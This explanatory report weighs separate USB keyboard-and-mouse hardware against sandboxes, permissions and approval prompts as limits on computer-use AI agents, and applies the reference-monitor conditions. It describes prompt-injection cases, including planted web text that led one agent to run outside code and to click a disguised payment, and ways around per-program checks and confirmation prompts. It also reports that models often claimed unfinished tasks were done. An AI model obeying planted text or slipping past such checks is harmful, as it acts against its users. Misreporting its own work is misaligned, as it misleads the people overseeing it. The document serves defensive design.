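# Separate keyboard-and-mouse hardware as a limit on what AI agents can do

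## What it means to put an AI agent behind a separate keyboard and mouse

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Most agents run on the computer they operate or have a software connection to it. An agent can also work from a separate machine, through a small device that plugs into the computer's USB port and behaves like a keyboard and mouse. Suppose an agent on a laptop has to fill in an expenses form on a desktop computer. A video cable carries the desktop's picture to the laptop, and the USB device sends the agent's keystrokes and mouse movements to the desktop. No network joins the two machines, and nobody has installed anything on the desktop. The agent finds the first empty box in the picture, clicks there, types a name, and checks the next picture to see whether the name has appeared. It continues through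 the form until it reaches the submit button.

In *HIDAgent*, Bigham (2026) built such a link from three off-the-shelf parts costing less than $30 and used it to run agents on phones and computers across four operating systems. In Bigham's terms, the target computer is the one the agent operates, and the control computer is the separate machine that runs the agent's software and sends its actions to the target.

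Administrators have for years used similar hardware called a KVM, for keyboard, video and mouse. A KVM connects those three to a computer, and an IP-KVM does so over a network. According to Intel's *Remote Access with KVM over IP*, an administrator can control a PC as if working on it in person, even when the machine has stopped responding. Skyforest (2026), in *A Capable KVM Built With The ESP32*, describes a home-built version that captures a computer's video output and appears to that computer as a standard keyboard and mouse. In July 2026, the company Sipeed announced a KVM about the size of a smartwatch. It gives AI agents direct access to the target computer's screen, keyboard and mouse, according to Whittaker (2026) in *NanoKVM-Go Brings AI-Powered Hardware Control to Linux*. The device is attractive because the target needs no screen-sharing software, as It's FOSS's *Sipeed's New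 KVM Wants AI Agents to See and Control Your Screen* explains.

All of this hardware exists to extend someone's reach. Using it to restrain an agent would reverse that purpose, but a restraint could be useful because agents make ordinary mistakes and can be misdirected. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for screen control by its Claude models, warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds on webpages or in images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Text planted to cause this is called a prompt injection.

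The usual restraints on AI agents are software permissions and sandboxes. A software permission is a rule an operating system or application uses to limit what a program or account may do, such as which files it may open. A sandbox is a software environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that confines a program. Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (Long, 2026) describes a setup that goes further, keeping coding agents under an unprivileged account inside a virtual machine with its own firewall. Long's main fear is that a flaw in the operating system's kernel could let an attacker into Long's own account. An input gate is a device between the agent and its target that can pass, delay, log or block keyboard and mouse events. It would differ from these restraints because it is a separate piece of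 hardware with its own program.

### Three arrangements

Whether an input gate can restrain an agent depends on where the software that carries out the agent's actions runs. The language model itself usually runs in its developer's data centre and does not operate a mouse directly. In Anthropic's tool, the model only returns requests, of 17 kinds, such as a left click at given coordinates or a string to type. Software on the customer's side carries them out and sends back a new screenshot. Bigham modestly adapted Anthropic's standard code to redirect these requests, so that a model that would otherwise have clicked inside a virtual machine clicked on a physical phone.

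In the on-target arrangement, the software that carries out the requests runs on the target itself. The 2025 essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* points out that agents run this way generally inherit the full privileges of the user they work for. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses coding agents as if they were operating systems, likewise objects that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's authority by default. Such an agent can open files and start programs without sending keystrokes, so adding an external keyboard device would give it another way to act without removing any it already has.

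In the networked arrangement, the agent runs on a control computer but can still reach the target over a network, through a screen-sharing protocol such as VNC, a remote login, or a shared folder. Even if the agent normally does everything through an input device between the two machines, the device restrains it only as long as it doesn't use the network connection. Commercial KVMs can also do more than pass along keyboard and mouse input. Whittaker reports that Sipeed's product has Wi-Fi and can present files to the target as a virtual USB drive, so an agent with access to all its functions can give the target files as well as type on it.

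In the input-only arrangement, the agent runs on a control computer and can reach the target only through the input device, as in the expenses form example. The device can be a boundary only in this arrangement, because every effect the agent has on the target begins as a key press or mouse movement that the device has passed. The arrangement rules out a forgotten network cable, a wireless link that either machine joins automatically, and a cloud account that both machines can open, since a file the agent changes in that account will appear on the target without any typing.

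In the input-only arrangement, the agent still needs to see the screen to work, so it receives whatever is displayed there. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* lists usernames, licence numbers, private messages and notifications among the things an agent can capture this way. A gate on the keyboard and mouse doesn't limit what the agent sees unless its designer also filters the video.

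### Where a limit can sit

The agent in the expenses case can be limited in four places, which differ in what the limit can take into account and who could remove it.

One place to set limits is in the model and the software around it. The developer can train the model to resist planted instructions, the user can tell it not to submit anything above a certain amount, and the software that carries out its requests can stop and ask a person first. Anthropic's documentation advises developers who want such confirmations to check before each action, because the model may send several actions together and finish a multi-step operation in a single turn. Limits set here can use the most context, since the task, the conversation and the screenshots are all available. They are also the closest to the agent, which may be able to change the software that checks it if it can run commands on the control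 computer.

The target's operating system can also limit the agent, for example by requiring a password or by giving the agent an account with no access to the payroll files. Bigham stresses that an external input device does not bypass such protections. The agent still needs the password on a password-protected machine, and many computers, including Macs, prompt for permission before accepting a new input device. The essay on agent-use computers proposes to build on these mechanisms by treating each agent as a separate user, with an explicit list of the files, commands and network destinations it may use and a cap on its computing resources. The proposal does not require the agent to run on the target. An agent that types through a USB plug has the permissions of whichever account is logged in, so the choice of account matters as much as the choice of device.

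The device between the agent and the computer can also impose limits. It could refuse certain keys, slow the typing down, keep a log, or wait for a person to press a button. But it handles only keys and coordinates, so there is a semantic gap between its input and what an action does. For example, the same click submits a claim whether the claim is honest or false.

The last place to set a limit is the target's network connection, where a firewall or proxy outside the desktop can allow traffic only to the expenses system. This restriction applies equally to the agent, a person at the desk and any malicious program on the machine, so it works without identifying who is typing. It does not prevent damage that stays on the desktop, such as deleted files.

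### The reference-monitor conditions

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) provides a standard for judging any of these limits. The report, written for the US Air Force, covers how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. Until then, defenders had mostly tried to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson and a panel of specialists took up the harder case of a malicious user who already has legitimate access. Computer-use agents fit that description well, because someone has deliberately given them access and an attacker may be steering them.

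Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, a mechanism checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. That mechanism has to meet three conditions.

- It must always be invoked. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the conditions themselves.
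- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that its subject can alter gives no security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, includes alteration by hand as well as by program.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Without that, nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that the first condition holds.

The conditions conflict with one another, as Anderson showed with a Honeywell machine of the period. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. This check was simple and sound, but it was not always invoked, because the operating system ran with it switched off, even when working on a user's behalf. If the operating system itself is treated as the mechanism, then the mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

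An input gate meets the conditions if everything the agent does to the target passes through it, if neither the agent nor anything it controls on either computer can change the gate's program or settings, and if that program is short enough for someone to check in full.

Li and colleagues recently applied the same test to a range of software defences for agents. They found that rules written into a model's prompt meet none of the conditions, because the rules share the model's input with the untrusted text they are meant to govern. Defences outside the model did much better, and sandboxes on the host computer met all three conditions, which is evidence against the claim that only hardware can meet them. Li and colleagues also warn that a check outside the model is impossible to bypass only on the path it covers, which is equally true of hardware and software checks. In their experiments on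 commercial coding agents, a restriction on one tool did not apply to the others.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference monitor built around an agent in a virtual machine. It explicitly assumes that there are no channels besides the ones the monitor watches, and that the host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and correct. It does not consider escape from the virtual machine. A separate input device replaces an assumption about a large body of shared software with assumptions about cables and a small program, which may be easier to check.

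Even when the conditions are met, an agent can still act against its task. Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, which ensures that every effect of the agent passes through the monitor, from authorization, which decides which effects to allow. An agent that follows a planted instruction can work against its task while using only the access it was given, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Relying on strictness alone makes the agent much less useful. When Hempel and colleagues set their monitor to refuse every action its written policy did not clearly permit, the agent completed only 42.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with more than 80% for an agent with no defence.

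Anderson also listed the reference monitor's assumptions, including physical security and positive identification of every user at all times. A keyboard does not identify who is using it, so the target attributes each keystroke to whoever is logged in.

### The case for the device and the case against it

The best argument for a separate device starts from the weakness that Anderson found in the Honeywell machine. A software permission on the target depends on an operating system too large for anyone to verify in full, and an on-target agent runs on that same system. If the agent, or malicious code it has picked up, takes control of the system, it also controls the permissions. An input gate in an input-only arrangement does not depend on any software the agent can reach. It can have one task and a short program, and if its designer leaves out any means of updating it through either cable,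 a wholly hostile agent can still only request key presses and mouse movements. Anderson's report provides a precedent for relying on a narrow interface. It held that even the insecure computers of 1972 could support a secure system for database queries, provided that its builders were trustworthy and its users had access only to the query facilities.

The best argument against the device starts from the same precedent. Anderson's condition was that users could not do general programming through the query system. A keyboard attached to an ordinary computer fails that condition because whoever controls it can write a program and run it. Anderson judged that even restricted interfaces reduce the threat from a malicious user without eliminating it, and a full keyboard is far less restrictive.

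Moving an agent from a well-configured sandbox to a separate keyboard and mouse may even increase its authority, by giving it the powers of a person sitting at the desk. An agent running on the target machine can have its own account with limited permissions, and the operating system can tell its actions from its owner's. The operating system treats keystrokes from a USB device as the owner's. Bigham acknowledges that the toolkit could automate machines that an institution has locked down to prevent automation, such as school laptops that accept an external keyboard and mouse. Sipeed's KVM also works in the firmware settings, which Whittaker counts among its strengths. No operating system has loaded at that point, so its permissions do not yet apply.

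## What software permissions and sandboxes restrict

Once an operating system has loaded, an administrator can use software to limit an agent in six common ways. Each limit applies to a particular kind of object and depends on some component to enforce it.

| Limit | What the rule applies to | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Everything the account may open or run | The operating system |
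| File permissions | A file or folder | The operating system, or the agent's own application |
| Container or virtual machine | All the code inside it | The operating system's kernel (container) or a hypervisor (virtual machine) |
| Network allow-list | An address, domain or port | A proxy or firewall |
| Application allow-list | A program | The operating system, or the agent's own application |
| Approval prompt | One proposed action, or the use of one program | The agent's own application, which waits for an answer |

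The kernel is the core of the operating system, a hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, and a proxy is a server that relays network traffic.

### Accounts and files

Every program runs under some user account. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel checks whether that account may open it and returns an error if it may not. An agent with its own account therefore cannot open the payroll files if the account has no right to them, even if the agent follows a planted instruction to do so. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* recommends that an agent work only inside its own home folder, get access to other folders only when a task requires them, and never belong to a group with administrator powers.

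Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview feature that gives each agent its own account and desktop session, where it can click and type while the owner keeps working. The agent can request access to six folders in the owner's profile, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. In later preview builds, the owner can choose whether to allow each agent this access always, never, or only after a prompt. By default, the agent can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open and use any program installed for all users.

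The agent's own application can also enforce file rules. In Anthropic's Cowork, Claude works with a person's files and programs, and the user chooses which folders to connect. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, but some sessions still run on the user's device. In those sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the code that reads and writes files runs directly on the device, and a permission system inside the application limits it to the connected folders. A program like this normally has the user's own file rights, so the limit works only if the application checks it correctly.

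### Sandboxes and network lists

Programs in a container share the host computer's kernel, which limits which of the host's files and processes they can see. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and the hypervisor isolates it from the host. In Cowork's local sessions, the commands and code Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine. In cloud sessions, Anthropic creates a sandbox on its servers and destroys it when the session ends.

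Microsoft (2026) has announced Microsoft Execution Containers, a system for Windows that applies one set of policies to several kinds of isolation, starting with isolated processes. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported in October that the system was generally available and that tools for managing it across a company's computers would follow.

Code in a sandbox can still send data out if it has a network connection, so administrators often add an allow-list of destinations. The sandbox passes each connection to a proxy, which forwards it only if the destination is on the list. In Cowork's cloud sessions, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through it, and code in the sandbox cannot reconfigure it. For that traffic, this setup comes close to meeting Anderson's first two conditions, that a check always be invoked and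 that it be tamper-proof.

Claude can still reach the web in other ways. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that the network rules do not cover Claude's web search and web fetch tools, its connectors to other services, or its Chrome extension. An administrator who allows only one domain therefore does not limit Claude to reading that domain. Anthropic also says that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the access a user has given it.

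An address also reveals little about what a request will do. A proxy can check more than the address when requests have a fixed format, as they do in git, the version-control software. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks whether an agent is sending its changes only to its assigned branch, then adds the real login credential, which is never kept in the sandbox. A similar check for the expenses system would require a proxy that could recognise which of that system's requests submit a claim.

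### Application lists and approval prompts

Windows can allow only programs on an administrator's list to start, whether a person or an agent tries to start them. Many agent products use a different kind of list, which their own software enforces. When the model outputs a click command, the software carries it out only if the user has approved the program that would receive the click.

On a Mac, the operating system controls whether OpenAI's coding agent Codex can operate other programs at all, and Codex itself keeps track of which ones it may use. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that the user first gives Codex two system permissions, one to see the screen and one to click and type. Codex then requests separate approval for each program.

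Some lists also distinguish between kinds of input. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the documentation for Claude's coding software, describes three levels of control. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, can click and scroll in terminals and code editors but not type, and has full control of everything else. A USB device could not apply this rule by itself, because it cannot detect which program is in the foreground.

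Approving a single program can give an AI agent broad access to a computer. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes the warnings users see before approving certain programs. Approving a terminal is equivalent to giving Claude a command line, and approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets it read or write any file.

Approval prompts can be narrower because they can apply to a single action. In Cowork, users can approve actions by hand, have Claude review each action for safety before it runs, or skip approvals. In every mode, Claude asks before permanently deleting files. In its documentation on sandbox environments for Claude Code, Anthropic describes automatic review as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary, and tells developers who turn prompts off to run the whole session in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandboxing software.

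A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it appears. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) point out that the model usually decides whether an action is sensitive enough to need confirmation, so content that misleads the model about the action can also keep the prompt from appearing. People who see many prompts are also likely to start approving them out of habit. The researchers conclude that confirmation gives only a probabilistic signal. They want fixed rules outside the model to decide when an action needs authorization, with the model's judgment as one input.

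### Claude on the real desktop

Cowork tries a connector to the service first, then a browser, and operates the desktop only when neither will do. Most of the protections described above do not apply when it operates the desktop. Claude's file operations go through permission checks and its code runs in isolation, but its clicks and keystrokes go to the user's actual desktop. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". This is true even when the session runs in the cloud, because the Claude application on the user's computer still gives Claude access to that desktop.

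The remaining restrictions are checks in Anthropic's own software. Claude asks before using each program, users can block programs entirely, and a scanner looks for signs of prompt injection. Anthropic gives an example of what these checks miss. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

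The gap exists because the check applies only to the click. A click in the approved email program passes. The program then sends the operating system a request to open a web address, as it would for the user, and the operating system has no basis for blocking it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude can likewise affect a blocked program through an approved one, and advises users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government applications.

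This gap comes from the product, not the model. Developers who use Anthropic's API carry out the clicks with their own software, so they can put the whole desktop inside a virtual machine. The clicks then happen inside the sandbox, though the agent can still misuse any account signed in there.

### What Copilot Studio's access control blocks

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents, including agents that operate Windows with a virtual mouse and keyboard. By default, these agents can use any website or program on their machine. An agent's builder can turn on access control and list the websites and programs it may use.

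Microsoft states in its preview documentation that the list stops the model from acting on an unlisted site or program but not from opening it. Its example is an agent whose list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser. The agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, so the machine still contacts an unlisted site. Any attempt to interact with Bing after that, such as filling in a form, fails. The finished product, which Microsoft's release plan listed for general availability in May 2026, may differ from the preview.

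Microsoft recommends stricter limits outside the agent: a dedicated machine, an account with only the permissions the task needs, a browser policy that allows only trusted sites, and a Windows policy that allows only necessary programs. These would close much of the gap, because the browser and the operating system would block any other site or program.

Whether a company can set such policies depends on where the agent runs. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* lists three options: the company's own Windows machines, a pool of cloud PCs enrolled in the company's management system, and a browser that Microsoft hosts. The hosted browser is the quickest to set up, but the company's device policies do not apply to it, and Microsoft advises against using it in production.

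The login an agent uses matters as much as its list of approved websites. An agent in Copilot Studio uses its builder's credentials by default, and Microsoft warns that anyone who uses such an agent when it is shared can act with the builder's access on the machine the agent uses. If a payroll manager builds an expenses agent and shares it with the office, a junior colleague may be able to use the manager's rights through it. The list of approved websites would not prevent this, since it is the same for both people. Builders can avoid this by requiring each user to supply their own credentials.

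### The location of the check and the rights of the session

In many of these products, the code that enforces the limit runs on the machine the agent operates. OpenAI therefore prevents Codex from operating terminal programs or its own window, since doing so could bypass its security policies. Codex also cannot sign in as an administrator or approve the Mac's security prompts. These exclusions are sensible, but they depend on OpenAI having identified every program Codex could use to get around the rules.

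The kernel also runs on the same machine, but an ordinary account cannot change it without exploiting a flaw. That makes a file permission much harder for an agent to remove than an application setting it can click on. A proxy or hypervisor outside the agent's environment is even harder to reach.

Restrictions inside a sandbox can also fail. Jones and colleagues tested mainly OpenAI's Operator, an agent that worked in a hardened browser inside a container. In one test, text planted on a web page led the agent through steps that each looked ordinary but together resulted in an outsider's code running in the container. This is evidence of a weakness more in the restrictions within the container, which were supposed to prevent this, than in the container's boundary. Jones and colleagues attribute such failures partly to designers who judged actions one at a time and did not expect an agent to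 plan over many steps. OpenAI has since added mitigations.

An agent can also do harm without breaking any restriction, because it has the rights of the session it works in. In another test, Operator clicked what appeared to be a button leading to a blog. The click submitted a simulated payment on a different site where the user was signed in, and nothing in the logs distinguished it from a click by the user. OpenAI warns Codex users that websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as the user's.

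In their survey *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this by separating the action a model chooses from the permission the system uses to carry it out. A click is a minor action, but it can confirm the deletion of a database. A typed command usually has more direct power over files and programs, yet it is often easier to log and review. Mouse and keyboard actions are the most general kind, since they work on almost any visible interface. Chen and colleagues add that the cause of a failure may lie much earlier. For example, a harmful click may be possible only because someone gave the agent too powerful an account during setup.

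A separate input device would move the check off the machine the agent operates, but it would not change the session's permissions.

### The case for withholding the capability

*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues that designers should start from those rights. Its "agent-as-user" proposal calls for giving each agent a separate account and a narrow interface to each program that leaves out any capability the agent should not have. Suppose someone wants an agent to draft emails but not send them. On an ordinary screen, an agent that can write the draft can also click the send button, so the user has to trust the model not to click it or rely on other software to recognise the button. Under the proposal, the email program would offer the agent a command for creating drafts but none for sending them.

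Developers would not need to completely rewrite existing programs for this, because clicking a button already calls a function inside the program, and they could let agents call some of those functions directly. A trusted background service would collect the commands that each running program offers, check every request against the agent's permissions, and keep a record. The essay also cites research in which agents performed better through programming interfaces than through screens.

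This is a serious objection to the separate keyboard and mouse, because they restrict an agent to the same interface that is too broad according to the proposal. Current products partly support it. Anthropic and OpenAI both direct their agents to use structured connections where these exist, and Anthropic describes screen control in Claude Code as the broadest and slowest method.

But someone has to build the narrow interfaces. The main advantage of the screen, as conceded in the essay, is that it works with existing systems. Anthropic's examples of where Claude needs the screen include internal dashboards and specialised tools that have no connector, so there is no limited set of commands to grant.

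Computers already support separate user accounts, but Alpert (2025) observes in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that in practice everyone does all their work under one. Alpert also sees no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except, for example, the password manager and the bank. Alpert prefers cloud machines, and browsers that enforce a user's choice of which sites an agent may use.

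A limited account would also stop an agent that works through a separate keyboard and mouse from opening the payroll files. But if the agent is allowed to use an email program, the account could not let it draft emails while preventing it from sending them.

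## How a device poses as a keyboard and mouse

The target computer treats a separate input device as an ordinary keyboard and mouse, so the device gets the permissions of whichever account is logged in. It does not need to exploit a flaw, because it follows the same public standard as a real keyboard, the *Device Class Definition for Human Interface Devices (HID)* (2001). The USB Implementers Forum (USB-IF), the industry body behind USB, still presents this version of its standard on its *Human Interface Devices (HID) Specifications and Tools* page.

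USB HID (human interface device) is the USB device class for keyboards, mice and similar devices. The standard also covers devices that may not need a person to operate them but send data in a similar format, such as bar-code readers, thermometers and voltmeters. Input emulation means producing keyboard and mouse signals by machine, here with a device that the target computer detects as real hardware.

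### How the computer recognises the device

When someone plugs in a USB device, the computer requests stored records called descriptors. One gives a vendor number, a product number and a version, and can refer to text such as the manufacturer's name and a serial number. Another gives the device's class, which is 3 for all HID equipment. A report descriptor gives the format of the data the device will send, for example three one-bit buttons and two eight-bit movements. The computer's HID driver uses this description to interpret the data, so a new keyboard usually works without its own software.

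One device can have several interfaces, each with its own class. USB-IF gives the example of a keyboard with a built-in pointing device, which has one interface for the keys and one for the pointer. A device can also combine HID with other classes, so a KVM like Sipeed's can provide a virtual drive over the same cable that carries an agent's typing and clicking. What an agent can do through the cable therefore depends on which interfaces the designer included.

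After this exchange, the keyboard can send data only when the computer polls it, which happens at regular intervals. It sends a HID report, a short data packet that records which keys are down. A mouse reports its buttons and movements the same way. In USB-IF's example, the computer polls every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times a second. If each letter takes one report for the press and one for the release, a device polled at that rate can type 50 letters a second, well beyond human speed.

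The firmware that starts a computer has little room for code that reads report descriptors, so the standard defines a fixed format, the boot protocol, which firmware can use without reading them. A device that supports the boot protocol can work in the firmware settings.

### What a keyboard sends

In the boot format, a keyboard report is eight bytes long. The first byte has one bit for each modifier key: the left and right versions of Ctrl, Shift, Alt and the Windows or Command key. The second byte is reserved. The last six bytes hold the codes of up to six other keys that are down.

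USB-IF's *Universal Serial Bus HID Usage Tables* (2004) give the code for each key. The A key has the code 04 for both the small and the capital letter. If Caps Lock is off and someone types "a", then holds the left Shift key and types "A", the keyboard sends these reports, written here in hexadecimal:

| What the person does | Modifier byte | Reserved byte | Six key codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses A | 00 | 00 | 04 00 00 00 00 00 |
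| Releases A | 00 | 00 | 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Presses left Shift | 02 | 00 | 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Presses A | 02 | 00 | 04 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Releases A | 02 | 00 | 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| Releases left Shift | 00 | 00 | 00 00 00 00 00 00 |

A machine can press Shift and A in one report and release both in the next, so a capital A takes two reports instead of four. Adafruit's keyboard library for small circuit boards has a single command for this.

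Each report lists the keys that are down, in no meaningful order, and the computer compares it with the previous report to detect changes. If a key stays down, the computer controls when the letter repeats. An input gate that reads this traffic must therefore store earlier reports to reconstruct what the agent typed.

The codes also stand for key positions rather than characters. The key marked Y on a North American keyboard is typically marked Z on a German one, and USB-IF advises manufacturers to use the same code for both. The target's language setting determines which letter appears, so a gate needs that setting to identify letters and forbidden words reliably.

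### Pointer reports and the Caps Lock light

A basic mouse report takes three bytes, one for the buttons and one each for horizontal and vertical movement. Each movement byte holds a number from −127 to 127, the change in position since the last report. USB-IF calls this relative data. Drawing tablets usually send absolute data, which is a position measured from a fixed origin.

The difference between absolute and relative devices hardly matters to a person, who watches the pointer and corrects its course. An agent finds a button's coordinates in a screenshot. Software can convert those coordinates directly for an absolute device, but for a relative one it must first know where the pointer is and how far each movement will carry it. A gate has the same difficulty, because a relative mouse report that contains a click does not show where on the screen the click lands.

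The computer also sends a small message back to the keyboard. When someone presses Caps Lock, the keyboard reports the key like any other and does not switch on its own light. The computer decides whether Caps Lock is now on and sends a one-byte report with a bit for each indicator light. An emulated keyboard can receive this report too, so the report is a return path (a route by which information flows from the target back to the agent) and a possible leak. The main return path is the captured screen.

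### What the protocol does not prove

The basic protocol gives a computer no way to verify who made a device. USB-IF assigns vendor numbers to companies, but the device supplies the number to the computer, and the HID definition has no step for verifying it. The manufacturer name and serial number are also text in the device's descriptors. USB-IF's sample descriptors use ACME and ABC123.

The protocol also does not prove who is typing. An eight-byte keyboard report has no field identifying the person or program behind it, so a report from an agent's device can be identical to one from the owner's keyboard. *KVM control via CH9329 USB HID emulator + HDMI capture*, a kit built from cheap parts, advertises this as useful for security testing.

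An optional USB extension can deal with the first problem. USB-IF (2019) launched a programme that lets a computer confirm cryptographically that a USB-C charger or device is authentic. According to USB-IF, applicants for a certificate need their own vendor number, and the certificate confirms the holder's identity. A company that makes input devices for agents could presumably qualify. Its certificate would show who made the device, but not whether a person or an agent was using it.

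### How HIDAgent carries a click

Bigham needed extra hardware for HIDAgent because the USB chips in most computers can receive HID input but not produce it. A Raspberry Pi Pico, a $4 circuit board with a small processor, can produce it. The Pico's only USB port has to connect to the target, so the control computer has to connect to the Pico another way. Bigham chose the Pico's serial connection over Wi-Fi, which would have required the Pico and the control computer to join the same network. Many laptops have no serial connection, so a $6 adapter with a CH340 chip links the laptop's USB port to the Pico. The third part converts the target's HDMI video into a USB signal that the control computer can capture.

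When a model requests a click, HIDAgent's software on the control computer sends a text command, such as `{"type": "click", "x": 121, "y": 2145}`, through the adapter. The program on the Pico produces the corresponding HID input and replies `{"result": "success"}`. The reply confirms only that the Pico has sent the input. The click may have missed the button, or the button may have done nothing, so the agent has to check the next screenshot.

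Bigham found that targets did not handle commands reliably when they arrived much faster than a person would send them. The Pico's program therefore pauses between commands (for 0.1 seconds, for example). These pauses also act as a simple rate limit that runs outside the control computer.

The control computer requests clicks, pointer movements, text and key combinations, and the Pico's program turns these requests into HID reports. An input gate could divide the work the same way. The agent could then make only a few kinds of request, and the gate's designer would decide what kind of USB device the target detects. HIDAgent is not such a gate, because it is designed to carry out the agent's commands without screening them.

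HIDAgent can also keep a timestamped log of each command, with the screenshot and a mark where the command acted. Bigham used the log for debugging. It is stored on the control computer, so an agent that can run programs there might be able to change it. A log meant as evidence of what the agent did would have to be kept where the agent can't change it, such as on the device.

### Finding the pointer

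HIDAgent captures the screen at 1920 by 1080 pixels and crops any black border, such as the one around the image from an upright iPhone. It then has to convert positions in the cropped image into mouse movements. Operating systems scale and accelerate relative movements differently, so a request to move 100 units may not move the pointer 100 pixels.

HIDAgent solves this with an automatic calibration when someone first connects it:

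1. It sends several large movements up and to the left. The operating system stops the pointer at the edges of the screen, so the pointer ends in the top-left corner wherever it started.
2. It moves the pointer to the position it counts as (100, 100) and takes a screenshot.
3. It moves the pointer to (200, 100) and takes a second screenshot.
4. It compares the pictures to find how far the pointer actually moved.

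If a 100-unit movement command from HIDAgent shifts the pointer 150 pixels, the scale is 1.5 pixels per unit, so a button 600 pixels from the left edge is 400 units from that edge.

Other things on the screen can change between the screenshots. In Bigham's example, the seconds hand on an iPhone's clock icon moved. HIDAgent moves the pointer in one direction and looks for changes only in that direction, which helps it ignore the clock. To avoid the effects of pointer acceleration, it breaks long movements into 10-pixel steps.

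Setup was short on every platform. On the iPhone, Bigham had to turn on two accessibility settings, AssistiveTouch and Full Keyboard Access, before the mouse and keyboard worked, but the video needed no setup. Android displayed a request to allow video mirroring, and HIDAgent did not work until someone accepted it. Macs and Windows computers opened keyboard configuration windows, which the user could dismiss or ignore.

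### The five prototypes

Bigham built five prototypes to show what the toolkit can do. The Extensible UI Agent connects existing AI models to the device. One version uses Claude, and another runs entirely on the control computer, using Google's Gemma model and a program called Omniparser that finds buttons and text in screenshots. Universal UI Data Collection clicks on random parts of the screen and saves each new screen it finds as training data for other systems.

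Screen Reader Anywhere turns the image on the target's screen into an accessible web page on the control computer. A blind person could use it to operate a friend's phone or a public kiosk with their own screen reader. When the person clicks or types on the web page, HIDAgent repeats the action on the target. The Helpful Observer answers questions about the screen, such as what a flight costs in US dollars.

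In the Cross-Device Interaction prototype, the agent used a laptop to look up how to turn on high contrast on an iPhone. Bigham then unplugged HIDAgent from the laptop and connected it to the phone, where the agent could change the setting. The agent kept what it had learned because its memory was on the control computer. This is convenient for the user, but it also lets an agent carry information between two machines that have no connection to each other. If an agent works on a payroll computer and then on a public-facing one, separate cables do not keep the payroll data from reaching the second machine.

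### How well the agents worked

Bigham's evaluation was informal and gave no success rates. The agents tried common tasks on Android, iOS, Mac and Windows, such as opening a new note with a particular title. They completed some steps, and Claude did substantially better than the local model. Both had trouble opening the right program on Android, which had no dedicated keyboard shortcut for it. Advising the agent to consider which platform it was looking at prevented some errors, such as trying to open Firefox on an iPhone.

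The agents were weakest on large desktop screens, where they often misjudged where a button was. Bigham tried reducing the screen to less than 1,000 pixels in each direction, as Anthropic suggested, but accuracy was still poor.

Models have improved a lot since then. OSWorld is a standard test of how well agents operate desktop programs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists an August score of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, which worked through the screen alone. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They used only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, which is all that HIDAgent provides. These benchmarks show that the model is no longer the main obstacle for ordinary office tasks, though they don't test a capture cable or a calibrated pointer.

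Longer tasks are still difficult. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* scores Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, but at only 41.7% when tasks count only if fully completed. The run used the same screen resolution as HIDAgent's captures, but with some changes to the tasks and grading. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where agents went wrong, and found that mistaken clicks were still among the important failures.

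The office test also gives an idea of how much limiting an agent to a keyboard and mouse would lower its scores and raise its costs. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a third to half of the cost, when Artificial Analysis gave them code tools in place of the browser.

Models lost most of their points in this test by misreading the screen, and they usually reported the work as done anyway. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence of what it did, even if nobody has attacked or misdirected it. A log kept on a separate device would at least show which keystrokes and clicks the agent sent.

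### Products that offer agents the same route

Several developers now sell or publish similar equipment for agents. *AgentKVM*, by iamtwz, describes an early-stage command-line tool for controlling phones, tablets and PCs. According to its installation page, the tool requires a NanoKVM-USB, which plugs into the agent's computer and receives the target's HDMI picture.

Unlike HIDAgent, AgentKVM sends absolute pointer coordinates, which run from 0 to 4096 across the display. A button halfway across is therefore at 2048, regardless of the target's mouse acceleration. The software still has to locate the display within the captured picture. AgentKVM's instructions for agents describe one mode for phones, whose picture may fill only part of the frame, and another for computers.

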